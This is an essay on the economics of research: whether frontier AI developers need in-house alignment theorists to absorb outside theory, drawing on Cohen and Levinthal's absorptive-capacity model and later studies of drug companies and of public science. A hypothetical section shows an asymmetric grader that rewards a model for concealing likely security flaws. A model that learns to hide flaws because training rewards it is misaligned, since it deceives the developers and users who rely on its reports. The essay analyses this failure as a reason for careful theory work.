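# Do AI developers need in-house theorists to use outside alignment theory?

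## What is the argument for keeping alignment theorists inside AI developers?

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to know whether they do. Universities, non-profit institutes and independent researchers produce much of it, with money from governments, foundations and donors. The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can read the published results like anyone else. It is less clear whether they also need in-house theorists, meaning employees who work mainly on alignment theory. One argument that they do comes from the economics of industrial research. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal proposed around 1990 that firms do research partly so that they can use other people's research.

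### Why outsiders pay for research

The standard economic view of research goes back to Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Copying it costs little, so the first buyer can become a competing seller. Buyers also can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Patents help only partly, because a firm that uses an idea reveals some of it, and employees who change jobs take ideas with them.

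Basic research fares worst on this account because its results feed into further research, where their value is hardest to trace and to charge for. Arrow concluded that private firms will invest too little in research, that the shortfall grows as the research becomes more basic, and that governments or other bodies not governed by profit and loss should finance it. Nelson had reached a similar conclusion from the unpredictability of basic research, whose benefits scatter across many industries while a firm can use only those that fall in its own lines of business. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) also recalled the argument that universities and public laboratories are better places for basic research than business laboratories because they are more willing to make their findings fully public.

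Economists use the word spillover for knowledge that one organisation produces and others can use without paying, and alignment theory fits this description well. A developer that pays for a proof and publishes it lets its rivals use it for free, but if it keeps the proof secret, it loses the outside theorists who might have found a mistake in it. If spillovers were the only consideration, each developer would do best to leave theory to outsiders and read it for free, and outside funders would have to pay. Some already do. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), a paper on why alignment training "cannot instill norms", lists part-funding in its acknowledgements from Germany's federal research ministry and from the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, the country's main public research funder.

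### Published knowledge is not free to use

In *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, Leahy and Neary (2007) describe the standard view as being that information is almost impossible to own and costless to acquire. These claims are separate, because a theorem that nobody can own can still be expensive to use. Arrow argued for distributing information freely on the condition that transmitting it costs nothing, and he thought the cost was often very low.

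*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) examines the work a firm must do to use outside knowledge. It defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it "to commercial ends". For an AI developer facing a year's output of alignment papers, recognising value means picking out the few that matter and having good reasons to discard the rest. Assimilating a paper means understanding it well enough to say what would change if one of its conditions changed. Applying it means altering something the developer does, such as a training run, an experiment or a safety assessment, though not all of these uses are commercial, as the original definition requires. A firm can fail at any of the three steps, but failures to recognise a paper's value go unnoticed because nobody in the firm knows what it missed.

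Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm can take these steps mostly because of knowledge it already has. They drew on psychology research in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Brief exposure to a subject does little, and people need long practice on related problems before the skill transfers. These findings are about individuals, and applying them to companies is an analogy. Cohen and Levinthal qualified it by noting that a firm's absorptive capacity also depends on how knowledge moves between its departments, so one well-read employee does not give that capacity to the whole firm.

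A firm's own research therefore produces new findings and also improves its ability to use the findings of others. The two economists had made this point a year earlier in *Innovation and Learning* (1989), with a formal model and a test on American manufacturers. It could explain why some firms pay for basic research whose results mostly become public. They may want the background knowledge more than the results.

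Much of the older view still holds after this reply. Aghion and Jaravel (2015) point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that even with absorptive capacity taken into account, a competitive market does not produce the best outcome for society. Outside funders may therefore still have to pay for most alignment theory. But according to the reply, whoever wants to use the theory also bears a cost, which a grant to a university does not cover.

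### What alignment theorists do, and a hypothetical paper

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a developer uses for training. For example, a developer may want honest answers but can only reward answers that a grader approves of. Theorists try to work out when success on the proxy carries over to the objective. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on large language models, includes among the field's basic questions whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable.

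Some of the work is separating concepts that everyday language treats as the same. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which matches the facts, from an honest one, which reports the system's own best guess. The paper then proves when the two are guaranteed to coincide and when they are not. The distinction matters in practice because a system rewarded for true answers wherever the developer knows the truth may still behave dishonestly on questions unlike those in its training.

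Experiments on trained models give a different kind of knowledge from theorems. An experimenter might ask a model ten thousand questions with known answers and count the false replies, but the count may not hold for next year's model or for questions that no human can check. A theorem covers only systems that meet its assumptions, but it covers all of them, including those nobody has built yet. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by researchers at LawZero, Mila, Berkeley and elsewhere, proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are. The paper offers an argument for that rarity. To rely on the result, a developer would have to decide whether its own training satisfies these assumptions.

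A hypothetical case shows what such a decision involves. An outside paper proves that a certain training method rewards honest answers. The model answers a yes-or-no question, a grader gives a verdict of its own, and the model earns one point if the two agree. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The grader is right more than half the time.
2. The grader errs equally often whether the true answer is yes or no.
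3. The model cannot predict which questions the grader will get wrong.

Let *p* be the probability the model assigns to the answer it rates more likely, and *e* the grader's error rate. On average, the honest answer earns (2*p* − 1)(1 − 2*e*) more points than the dishonest one. If *p* is above one half and *e* is below one half, both factors are positive, so the honest answer earns more.

Suppose a developer wants to use the method to train a model to report security flaws in computer code. Its grader never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of real flaws. If the model assigns a 60% probability to a program having a flaw, the grader will report one with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The honest answer, "flaw", therefore earns 0.42 points on average, while "no flaw" earns 0.58, so training rewards the model for concealing likely flaws. With a worse grader, which errs 30% of the time in both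 directions, the honest answer earns 0.54 and "no flaw" earns 0.46.

An engineer who compared the two graders on accuracy alone would pick the wrong one. Picking the right one requires understanding that the proof relies on the symmetry of the errors, and knowing how the developer's graders actually fail. The assumption about prediction is even harder to check. If the grader is an earlier version of the same model, the two may share blind spots, and the model in training may learn to predict them. Whether this happens depends on details of the training set-up that the developer may not have made public.

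### Five premises

The case for in-house theorists as absorbers of outside work needs all five of the following premises, and each can fail.

1. Outside theory contains something that a developer can use. It need not be a recipe, because a proof that some method cannot work is also useful to a developer that was about to rely on it. But the theory may concern idealised systems too far from real ones, and *Alignment via Generalization* states that the field lacks a general theory that yields useful guarantees. If there is little to absorb, there is little reason to pay for the ability to absorb it.

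2. Using that theory takes considerable prior knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal allow for the opposite extreme, in which anyone can pick up outside knowledge without special expertise and a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity. They expect learning to be harder when knowledge is complex, when it builds on earlier findings, when the field moves fast and when the producers did not have the firm's needs in mind. They also expect it to be harder when nobody has written the knowledge down explicitly, and on that count theory should be easy, since few things are more explicit than a proof. In the hypothetical case the proof is the easy part, and the difficulty lies in matching its assumptions to a real grader.

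3. People acquire the knowledge mainly by doing theory. This is stronger than anything Cohen and Levinthal claim. They list several sources of absorptive capacity, including manufacturing experience and sending staff for advanced technical training, and of basic research they write only that some firms may do it for this reason. Their evidence on practice does favour people who have struggled with similar problems over people who have read about them. Still, an experimental researcher with a good mathematical education might have caught the asymmetric grader, and a theorist who had never seen a training run might have missed it.

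4. The knowledge has to sit inside the firm. Cohen and Levinthal thought that consultants, acquisitions and new hires were of limited use where the knowledge must mesh with a firm's other activities, because much of what matters is specific to the firm and people learn it only by working there. They quote V. A. Vyssotsky, who argued in a 1977 Bell Laboratories report that researchers had to understand both the state of the art and the telephone system's own problems. That was a laboratory defending its place in its parent company. The point about new hires also cuts against a quick fix, since a theorist fresh from a university knows no more about the developer's graders than a consultant does. And a developer could show an outside theorist its grading records under a confidentiality agreement, in which case employment would matter less than access.

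5. The developer gains enough to cover the cost. A theorist who stops a developer from relying on a bad training method may save it an expensive failure, but the public shares in the benefit of safer systems and does not pay the salary. Even a firm that would gain may fail to see it. Cohen and Levinthal warn that the benefits of absorptive capacity are indirect and that a firm needs some of it already in order to value it properly. Where the knowledge lies far from a firm's ordinary business, the investment may not occur to the firm at all.

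The argument needs all of these premises to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them looks. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a one in three chance. Premises can also be partly true, and the consequences depend on which one fails. If outside theory is useless, nobody needs to employ people to absorb it. If only the last premise fails, the theorists would be worth having but the developer would not pay for them, which would be a reason for somebody else to pay or for a regulator to require the developer to employ them.

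Another, simpler reason to hire theorists is that they may prove something useful themselves. This reason doesn't depend on any outside literature, but it is subject to Arrow's objection, since rivals can read whatever the theorists publish.

If public grants for alignment theory multiply, a developer that employs theorists for their own results can cut back, because outsiders will now produce some of what it used to pay for. But a developer that employs theorists to absorb outside work will have more to absorb, and Cohen and Levinthal's model predicts that firms in that position will spend more on research where the outside knowledge is hard to learn. The daily work also differs, since a theorist who absorbs outside work may spend much of the year explaining to colleagues why a much-discussed proof does not apply to their training, which yields no paper. The same person can do both jobs,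 so a developer's theory publications are poor evidence of why it hired the people who wrote them.

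## What did Cohen and Levinthal show about why firms do research?

Cohen and Levinthal could not directly measure how much firms spend on learning to use other people's discoveries, because company accounts do not separate that money from what firms spend on making their own. Instead, they used the model in their 1989 paper to predict how a firm that does research partly to learn would change its spending as the outside knowledge around it changed. They then ran regressions to check whether American manufacturers had spent that way. They did not test their separate conjecture about basic research, which comes closest to the case of alignment theorists.

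### A firm's knowledge as an equation

The model splits a firm's new technical knowledge, *z*, into what the firm finds out for itself and what it takes in from outside:

*z* = *M* + γ(*M*, β) × (θ*R* + *T*)

- *M* is the firm's own research.
- *R* is the combined research of its rivals.
- θ (theta) is the share of that research that spills over, from zero if rivals keep everything secret to one if everything gets out.
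- *T* is useful knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities and government laboratories.
- γ (gamma) is the firm's absorptive capacity, here the share of the available outside knowledge that it can use. It lies between zero and one, rises with *M* and falls with β.
- β (beta) is the difficulty of absorption, meaning how much prior knowledge a firm needs before it can use the outside work.

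Because γ multiplies everything in the last bracket, a firm whose γ is zero learns nothing from outside research, however much of it there is. Many economists had treated γ as a fixed number, so that a firm received the same share of its rivals' findings whether it employed a thousand researchers or none. In the 1989 model, a firm gets its share only through its own research, *M*. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don’t Rush*, later combined the two ideas by giving each firm a minimum share without any research, which its own research could then increase. A developer without theorists probably has such a minimum too, since its engineers can read abstracts and hear about striking results from friends.

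In the case of alignment theory, *M* is the work of a developer's in-house theorists, and *T* includes the theory that outside funders pay for. Applying the equation here also means accepting Cohen and Levinthal's assumptions that a firm does research to make a profit, that its own knowledge raises its profit, and that its rivals' knowledge lowers it. A proof that made AI systems safer but not more profitable would give such a firm no reason to spend anything.

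### Why harder knowledge can mean more research

In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm does more research when outside knowledge becomes harder to use, even though it gets less out of the literature. This happens for two reasons.

First, an extra unit of research yields one unit of new knowledge and slightly raises γ, the share of outside knowledge the firm absorbs. If outside knowledge is easy to learn, γ is already close to one and more research hardly raises it, but γ has further to rise if that knowledge is harder.

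Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that the outside pool, θ*R* + *T*, is 100 units, and that a firm absorbs the share *M*/(*M* + β). This formula is only an illustration, but it rises with *M* and falls with β, as γ should. A firm with 10 units of research and a difficulty, β, of 2 absorbs 83.3 units. An eleventh unit of research would bring that to 84.6, a gain of 1.3. If the difficulty rises to 10, the firm absorbs only 50 units, but an eleventh unit of research would bring that to 52.4, a gain of 2.4, so the firm has more reason to do research.

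The firm may also spend more on research and still absorb less than before. To absorb 83.3 units again, it would need 50 units of research, five times what it had. A firm in a difficult field can therefore spend heavily on research and yet make poor use of the outside literature.

The second reason is that rivals also find difficult knowledge hard to use, so they gain less from what leaks out of the firm. The firm keeps more of the benefit of its own discoveries, which makes them more worth paying for. This step works only if the firm's own findings are as hard to use as the outside ones, an assumption built into the equation by applying the same kind of γ to both. That could easily be untrue for an AI developer. It might spend years learning to use a difficult body of outside theory, and the result might be a one-line change to its training method that any rival could copy in an afternoon.

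The same reasoning applies when the amount of outside knowledge increases. In the example with a difficulty of 10, doubling the pool to 200 units doubles the absorption gain from the eleventh unit of research, to 4.8. With a difficulty of zero, the firm absorbs the whole pool without doing any research, so doubling the pool gives it no extra reason to do research. Cohen and Levinthal therefore predicted that firms would do more research when there was more outside knowledge, if that knowledge was hard to learn, and this became the main prediction in their test.

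### How spillovers can encourage research

Arrow and Nelson had treated spillovers purely as a deterrent to research, and the 1989 model keeps that deterrent. When θ rises, rivals get more of the firm's findings and its profit falls. But the pool of rivals' findings also grows, and the firm can use it only in proportion to γ, which it has to build through its own research. In the older models, the firm received its share of that pool however much research it did, so a larger pool benefited the firm but gave it no reason to do more research.

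Cohen and Levinthal write cautiously in their 1989 abstract that spillovers within an industry "may encourage" research. Aghion and Jaravel add that the comparison is with a world with no knowledge spillovers.

Whether the encouragement outweighs the deterrent depends partly on difficulty and partly on how much a rival's progress hurts the firm. Cohen and Levinthal expected that progress to hurt less in industries with many competitors, where no single rival matters much. They also expected it to hurt less where customers respond strongly to price, because lower costs then bring new sales into the industry and rivals take fewer sales from each other.

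Only a few companies train frontier models, and they compete closely, which strengthens the deterrent. Alignment theory may be a partial exception. A better coding model wins a developer customers from its rivals, whereas a better proof about honesty might win very few and could prevent an accident that would hurt the whole industry. If so, a developer loses less when rivals learn its alignment results than when they learn its other research, and its incentive to learn from their alignment work matters more.

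The theoretical result is less secure than the abstract suggests. Grünfeld points out that Cohen and Levinthal could not solve the full game, in which each firm anticipates the others' reactions. They analysed the first-order effects and referred readers to a technical note with numerical simulations for the rest. Grünfeld then solved a two-firm version with a specific formula for absorption. In his model, a firm has a reason to do research because research helps it learn from its rival. But the rival has less reason to do research that the firm would learn from, which leaves the firm less to absorb. Absorption effects increase research only if they are weak or the market is small, and otherwise both firms do less.

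This objection applies mainly to learning from competitors. Grünfeld's model has no outside source of knowledge like *T*, and universities do not stop proving theorems because companies might use them. For a developer that reads academic theory, the simpler argument about difficulty is stronger than the argument about spillovers between rivals.

The 1989 model also assumes that the same research both produces new knowledge and helps a firm absorb outside knowledge, so a firm that wants more of one gets more of the other. This assumption matters more for deciding whom to employ. Anna Hammerschmidt (2009) separated the two in a model where firms choose how much to spend on "inventive" and on "absorptive" research. When spillovers increase, firms spend more on the absorptive kind. Grünfeld reports from an earlier version of her work that they spend less on research that cuts their own costs,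 so total spending could rise or fall. If developers can separate the two activities in practice, some might choose to pay people to read theory carefully and leave proving new theorems to others.

### When outside knowledge is too hard to use

The claim that harder knowledge calls for more research can hold only up to a point. If a body of work is so obscure that no amount of preparation would help, a firm has no reason to prepare. Leahy and Neary (2007) built this limit into a more general model in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*.

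Cohen and Levinthal measure the difficulty of using rivals' research on a scale from zero to one. At zero, a firm can use all of it without effort, and at one it can use none of it. At both ends, the firm's own research makes no difference to how much it absorbs, so it does research only for its own discoveries. Between the ends, it also does research to absorb more from its rivals. This motive must therefore grow as difficulty rises from zero and shrink as difficulty approaches one.

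The invented formula above behaves the same way, except that its difficulty has no upper limit. The outside pool is again 100 units.

| Difficulty (β) | Absorbed with 10 units of research | Absorbed with 11 units | Gain from the eleventh unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 83.3 | 84.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 2.4 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 0.9 |
| 990 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Leahy and Neary objected to the form of the 1989 equation, which assumes that extra difficulty always makes a firm's own research more useful for absorption. If so, the last column of the table would keep growing all the way down. They accept this as plausible when difficulty is low, but it contradicts the idea that there is some knowledge a firm cannot absorb at all. Cohen and Levinthal had discussed the easy extreme but gave no matching account of the hard extreme.

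The other complaint is that γ does not depend on the amount of outside research, so a firm with three theorists would absorb the same share of ten thousand papers as of ten. Cohen and Levinthal knew that a field's output matters, because they wrote that a firm needs a larger staff to keep up with a faster-moving field, but their equation can account for this only through β. Leahy and Neary let the share vary with the amount of outside research. That seems closer to the position of a small theory team when outside funding expands, since the team can read only a limited number of papers.

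They also use a formula from the economists Kamien and Zang to illustrate how large the absorption motive might be for two identical firms. If everything a firm can absorb from its rival is worth as much to it as its own research, the absorption motive raises the value of the firm's research by at most 25%, and that maximum occurs when difficulty is exactly one half. Nobody fitted this formula to data, so the 25% isn't evidence about real firms. But the example shows that a model can include an absorption motive and still have firms do most of their research for its direct results.

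Difficulty also changes how much of the benefit goes to others. In the same example with zero difficulty, a firm's research is worth as much to its rival as to itself, so the total benefit is twice the private benefit. At a difficulty of one half, the total is only 1.2 times the private benefit. Leahy and Neary conclude that the more a firm has to invest to absorb others' research, the smaller the spillover from research, which on its own would weaken the case for subsidising it. However, their calculation counts only lower production costs within the industry, so it leaves out the public benefit of safer AI systems.

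Leahy and Neary were describing how difficult it is to learn cheaper production methods from rivals, so applying their idea to university mathematics is an extension. The reasoning about the two extremes still applies, because it doesn't depend on where the knowledge comes from. If an outside theorist explains a result so clearly that any good engineer can apply it, the developer needs no theorist to absorb it. If the result concerns idealised agents that nobody knows how to relate to a real training run, an in-house theorist won't help either. The case for employing theorists to absorb outside work is strongest for results between these extremes.

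A paper's place on the scale depends partly on the firm reading it. Leahy and Neary list a firm's own capabilities among the factors that determine difficulty, along with the complexity of the research and how far its direction differs from the firm's own. A developer with a strong mathematical staff could find a proof demanding but usable, while the same proof could be too difficult for another developer to use.

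### The test on American manufacturers

Cohen and Levinthal combined Federal Trade Commission records with a survey of managers of industrial research laboratories. The records covered sales and research spending for individual business units, the parts of a firm that work in a particular industry. In the survey, Richard Levin and colleagues had asked the managers where the knowledge behind technical progress in their industries came from. The combined sample covered 1,719 business units belonging to 318 firms in 151 lines of business. Cohen and Levinthal used it to explain how much of its own money each unit spent on research from 1975 to 1977, as a percentage of its sales.

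Managers in the survey rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of eleven scientific fields was to progress in their industry. Cohen and Levinthal used a field's average rating to measure how much useful knowledge it offered. They had no measure of how hard that knowledge was to learn, so they judged this by the type of science. Basic science, in which they included biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics, is less targeted to firms' needs than applied fields such as metallurgy or materials science, so they inferred that firms would find it harder to use. If the model was right, research spending should rise more with the rating of a basic science than with that of an applied one.

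Cohen and Levinthal estimated one coefficient for all the basic sciences, 0.189, and one for all the applied sciences, −0.080. Taken literally, an extra point on the scale for a basic science was associated with higher research spending by about 0.19% of sales, or $1.9 million for a unit with sales of $1 billion. An extra point for an applied science was associated with slightly lower spending. These figures come from generalised least squares, a method that allows for some observations being noisier than others, applied to the 1,302 units in the sample that had research spending. The difference between the two coefficients was statistically significant at the 1% level with all three estimation methods they tried.

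The results for individual fields followed the same pattern with one exception. Computer science, which Cohen and Levinthal had classed as applied, had a coefficient similar to those of some basic sciences. They suggested that the field had been moving so fast that firms needed to do more research to keep up. This explanation fits their theory, but they offered it after seeing the result. If it is right, it is relevant to alignment research, which also moves fast.

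They made a similar prediction about where knowledge comes from. They ranked universities as the least targeted source, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, and expected the coefficients to decrease in that order. They did, but only some of the differences were statistically significant. The gap between government laboratories and materials suppliers was significant with two of the three methods, and the gap between materials suppliers and equipment suppliers with the third. They reported no significant difference between universities and government laboratories, so the evidence that universities in particular prompt companies to do more research is weaker than the ranking suggests.

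Cohen and Levinthal tested the argument about spillovers using managers' ratings of how well firms could protect their inventions through patents, secrecy, a head start and other means. Where protection is poor, more knowledge spills over. Better protection raised research spending more in industries that depended mainly on applied science than in those that depended mainly on basic science, a difference significant at the 5% level. So spillovers deterred research less in the basic-science industries, where outside knowledge was presumably harder to learn. Better protection also had a larger effect on research spending in industries dominated by a few firms, as the model predicts for rivals that can hurt each other.

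These results show that spillovers deter research to different degrees, but not whether they ever increase it on balance. Cohen and Levinthal therefore looked separately at the four broad industries for which they had enough data: food processing, chemicals, machinery and electrical equipment. In chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending was higher where spillovers were higher, even after they controlled for demand and for the relevance of science. With the Tobit method, which includes units that did no research, the estimates for these two industries narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. Cohen and Levinthal said that these regressions were not a direct test of their model. Results from two industries out of four, based on a simplified equation, support little more than the 1989 abstract's claim that spillovers "may" encourage research.

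### What the regressions left untested

The outcome in every regression is research spending. Cohen and Levinthal had no data on whether firms that spent more went on to use more outside knowledge, so they assumed the theory's central claim, that doing research helps a firm absorb such knowledge. They cited earlier studies that supported this claim, and later researchers have tested it more directly. The 1989 and 1990 papers add the finding that spending varied across industries roughly as it would if the claim were true and firms knew it.

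Other explanations could produce the same pattern. Research may be more profitable in industries close to basic science. Cohen and Levinthal observe that an advance in knowledge improves products far more in semiconductors than in steel, so a semiconductor firm might spend more on research even if it learned nothing from outsiders. Their controls for demand, protection of inventions and the age of an industry's plant account for some of the differences between industries, but probably not all. Causation could also run the other way, because research managers gave the ratings in a questionnaire dated 1983, several years after the spending that the ratings help to explain. A manager whose industry had long invested in physics might well call physics relevant.

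The ratings are averages for whole industries, so the results do not distinguish between firms in the same industry. They therefore do not show whether a developer with theorists makes better use of alignment theory than a competitor without them.

About 24% of the firms did no research in at least one year. Cohen and Levinthal could not settle whether learning conditions might affect a firm's decision to do research at all, or whether a firm might need some absorptive capacity before those conditions affect it. They therefore ran the regressions both with and without the units that had no research spending. If a firm does need some absorptive capacity first, a growing outside literature would lead developers that already employ theorists to hire more, but would have no effect on developers that employ none. Aghion and Jaravel similarly argue that in economies that lag behind the leaders,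 more outside knowledge may not strengthen the private incentive to build absorptive capacity when that capacity is low enough. The model in the regressions also covers only a single period, so it cannot test the 1990 argument about lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a field loses the ability to judge it.

For alignment theorists, the biggest gap in the evidence is that the spending figures cover all company-financed research and development, without separating basic from applied work. The basic sciences in the regressions describe the outside knowledge an industry draws on rather than the research its firms do. An electronics company may depend heavily on physics and spend its whole budget on developing products. So a high coefficient for physics does not show that firms did physics research to absorb outside physics.

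Cohen and Levinthal raise basic research in their 1990 paper after the results, in a discussion of implications. They write that firms "may conduct basic research less for particular results" than for the general background knowledge that lets them exploit new science quickly, whether by turning it into innovations of their own or by responding to a competitor's breakthrough. They don't say there how many firms have this motive, or how strong it is compared with the hope of a valuable discovery.

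They also contrasted their explanation with Nelson's. Nelson expected diversified firms to do the most basic research because its results are unpredictable. Cohen and Levinthal conjectured that a firm would do more basic research as its technology came to depend more closely on basic science, as had happened in pharmaceuticals, even if it sold few products. The two views lead to different predictions about a specialised firm in a science-based industry, a description that fits some AI developers. Cohen and Levinthal did not test the two views against each other in the 1990 paper.

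Cohen and Levinthal therefore did not show that firms do basic research mainly to absorb other people's research. They only conjectured that this might be one motive. To test whether it is the main one, a researcher would need separate figures for firms' basic research and a record of which outside discoveries those firms later used.

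## Does later evidence show that in-house science helps firms use outside science?

After 1990, economists often used scientific papers as a partial record of this kind. Many companies let their scientists publish, and each paper lists its authors and their employers. Counting these papers gives a rough idea of how much science a firm does and which universities it works with, neither of which appears in a research budget.

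In 1990, Nathan Rosenberg asked why firms pay for scientific research that their rivals can read. According to *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020), he thought that research often produced commercially valuable findings, and that even when it did not, it enabled firms to benefit from academic science. Either motive would lead a firm to hire scientists, so we cannot infer a firm's motive just from the fact that it employs them.

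### Drug companies and their academic co-authors

The most favourable evidence comes from the drug industry, where there was clearly outside science for firms to use. In *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Cockburn and Henderson (2001) describe how companies once found drugs by random screening. They tested thousands of compounds on laboratory animals to see what happened, which required little knowledge of how diseases work. By 1972, academic researchers had clarified a chain of reactions through which the body regulates blood pressure, and by 1975 several companies had used that work to design new tests. Their pharmacologists could then look for a compound that blocked one particular enzyme, rather than for anything that lowered blood pressure in rats.

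Cockburn and Henderson also compiled histories of 21 drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992 that two industry experts had picked for their effect on medical practice. Only five of the drugs had essentially no input from publicly funded research.

It is harder to show that in-house scientists were the reason companies could use this research. According to Cockburn and Henderson, Alfonso Gambardella found in a 1995 study that drug companies which published more papers in the 1970s and 1980s were more productive than their rivals. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies with better scientists produce more papers and more drugs.

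Cockburn and Henderson (1998), in *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, came closer to observing contact with outside science. They measured how often scientists at ten major drug companies wrote papers with publicly funded researchers, and called this a firm's "connectedness". Better-connected firms obtained a larger number of important patents per research dollar, and differences in connectedness corresponded to differences in research productivity of up to 30%.

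This adds to Cohen and Levinthal's account, because a company can employ many scientists who rarely work with anyone outside it. But in the working-paper version, *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, Cockburn and Henderson (1997) concluded, partly from interviews with senior managers and scientists, that firms had to invest significantly in their own basic research to maintain close links with academic science. This is presumably because academics have little reason to write papers with people who can't contribute to them.

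Cockburn and Henderson hesitated to put much weight on the 30%. Connected firms also had more star scientists and were more likely to promote researchers for their standing among academics. These firms may have had better staff or management in ways nobody measured. A company with a promising line of research may also attract academic co-authors, in which case productivity would be causing connectedness.

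Firms also have a reason to do in-house science that has nothing to do with learning. In 2001 Cockburn and Henderson cited a study by Scott Stern which found that researchers accept lower salaries for the chance to work on scientifically interesting projects. They added that academic reputation helps managers judge specialists whose work they cannot easily evaluate. A drug company might therefore let its scientists do and publish basic research to make good scientists cheaper to hire and easier to assess. If so, a company that publishes a lot may not have been trying to absorb outside science.

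### Industries catching up with the leaders

*Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and van Reenen, 2004) examined whether research spending helps whole industries catch up with their counterparts in the leading country, as well as produce new technology. If research builds absorptive capacity, industries that are further behind should benefit more from it, because they have more existing technology to adopt. Across industries in twelve OECD countries, the study found that research was important for both innovation and catching up. Workforce education and skills also played a major role in productivity growth, while trade had only a small effect.

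Griffith and colleagues conclude that studies using only American data may underestimate the return to research because they leave out how research helps industries absorb technology developed elsewhere. That would make sense if American industries were often the leaders and so had less to copy.

The OECD result is broader evidence than a study of ten drug companies, but it is less directly about theorists. It covers all research and development, most of which is not basic science. Catching up in productivity can mean adopting a better factory layout, which may require engineers rather than scientists. A frontier AI developer also has few companies to catch up with in building models, although it may be well behind a university group in some areas of alignment theory. The OECD result supports having in-house theorists only if learning theory from a university resembles learning production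 methods from a foreign competitor.

### Firms that use their own research

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer examined what happens to a firm's science after publication. Their 2020 manuscript, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021, covers about 800,000 papers by American listed companies from 1980 to 2015, with a sample of 3,807 manufacturing firms. They treated a patent's citation of a corporate paper as a sign that the invention had used the research. This let them distinguish papers cited by a firm's own patents from papers cited by its rivals' patents.

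Firms published more when their own inventions were more likely to use the research, and less when rivals' inventions were. Firms with more scientific output also tended to have higher market values, and this relationship was stronger if their own patents used the science and weaker if rivals' patents did. Arora and colleagues give the example of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com benefited from discoveries that Xerox failed to commercialise, but Xerox gained substantially from work close to its main business, such as the laser printer.

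They do not claim that these relationships are causal. A firm that expects to build a product from some line of research will both fund it and cite it. Patent citations are also an imperfect record of who used what, although earlier work cited in the paper suggests that citations to scientific papers are a better record than citations to other patents.

The results suggest that firms do research largely because they expect to use the findings, and that leaks to rivals discourage it, as Arrow argued. They offer little evidence on whether in-house research helps firms absorb outside science, because the study tracks knowledge leaving the firm, not knowledge arriving from universities. A firm could use its own papers in its patents and also learn a great deal from academics. But a company that publishes science may simply be doing research for its own use, and that explanation has to be ruled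 out before inferring from its papers that it is building absorptive capacity.

### What firms did when universities produced more science

*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) examines how established American companies change their own research when universities and other public institutions produce more science relevant to them. This is close to a test of the main prediction of Cohen and Levinthal's 1989 model, that firms do more research when there is more outside knowledge and it is hard to learn. Cohen and Levinthal had compared industries, whereas the 2023 study followed 3,372 listed companies over time, between 1986 and 2015.

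The study divides public science into three parts:

- **Published knowledge** is the stock of papers by authors outside companies. A paper counts as relevant to a firm if it belongs to a scientific field in which the firm itself has recently published.
- **Trained people** are new PhD graduates of American universities. A graduate counts as relevant if the abstract of the dissertation resembles the abstracts of the firm's patents, as judged by a language-processing algorithm.
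- **University inventions** are patents granted to American universities in the technologies in which the firm has patented.

The PhD measure can find connections that citations miss. Arifur Rahman finished a dissertation at MIT in 2000 on the wiring inside computer chips, and the algorithm matched it to patents held by the chip company Lattice. None of those patents cited the dissertation. But Lattice hired Rahman in 2001, and he later produced patents for the company.

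A simple comparison over time would be misleading. If someone discovers a promising new material, universities and companies will both do more research on it, even if neither learns from the other. Arora and colleagues therefore used changes in public science that came from congressional politics, not from new scientific opportunities.

Each federal agency that funds research gets its budget through particular House and Senate appropriations subcommittees. The researchers expected that narrow majorities would tend to raise spending, because they require more bargaining, and that Democrats would tend to favour larger budgets than Republicans. Both patterns appeared in the data, so the researchers could predict part of an agency's research budget from the subcommittees' membership alone.

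They then linked each agency to the fields it funds, and each field to the firms it matters to. Suppose one firm depends on biology funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another on physics funded by the Department of Energy. If the subcommittees responsible for the NIH become more evenly divided, the NIH's predicted budget rises, and the first firm can expect more relevant public science for reasons unrelated to biology. If that firm then changes its research more than the second firm does, the extra public science is a plausible cause.

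The method fails if the same politics affects firms in another way, for example by bringing them government contracts. The paper therefore controls for the federal grants and contracts each firm receives. It also controls for constant differences between firms and for changes that affect all firms in a given year.

The table gives their estimates for a one-standard-deviation increase in each part of public science, with the other two held constant. "Prominent scientists" are employees listed in a directory of accomplished North American researchers. The 2.5% figure comes from applying their method to their estimate for published papers.

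| Effect on the firm's | More university patents | More relevant PhD graduates | More published papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | −51% | +53% | no clear effect |
| Publications | −33% | +22% | no clear effect |
| Prominent scientists | −8% | +9% | about +2.5% |
| Research spending | −38% (not significant at 5%) | +33% | no clear effect |

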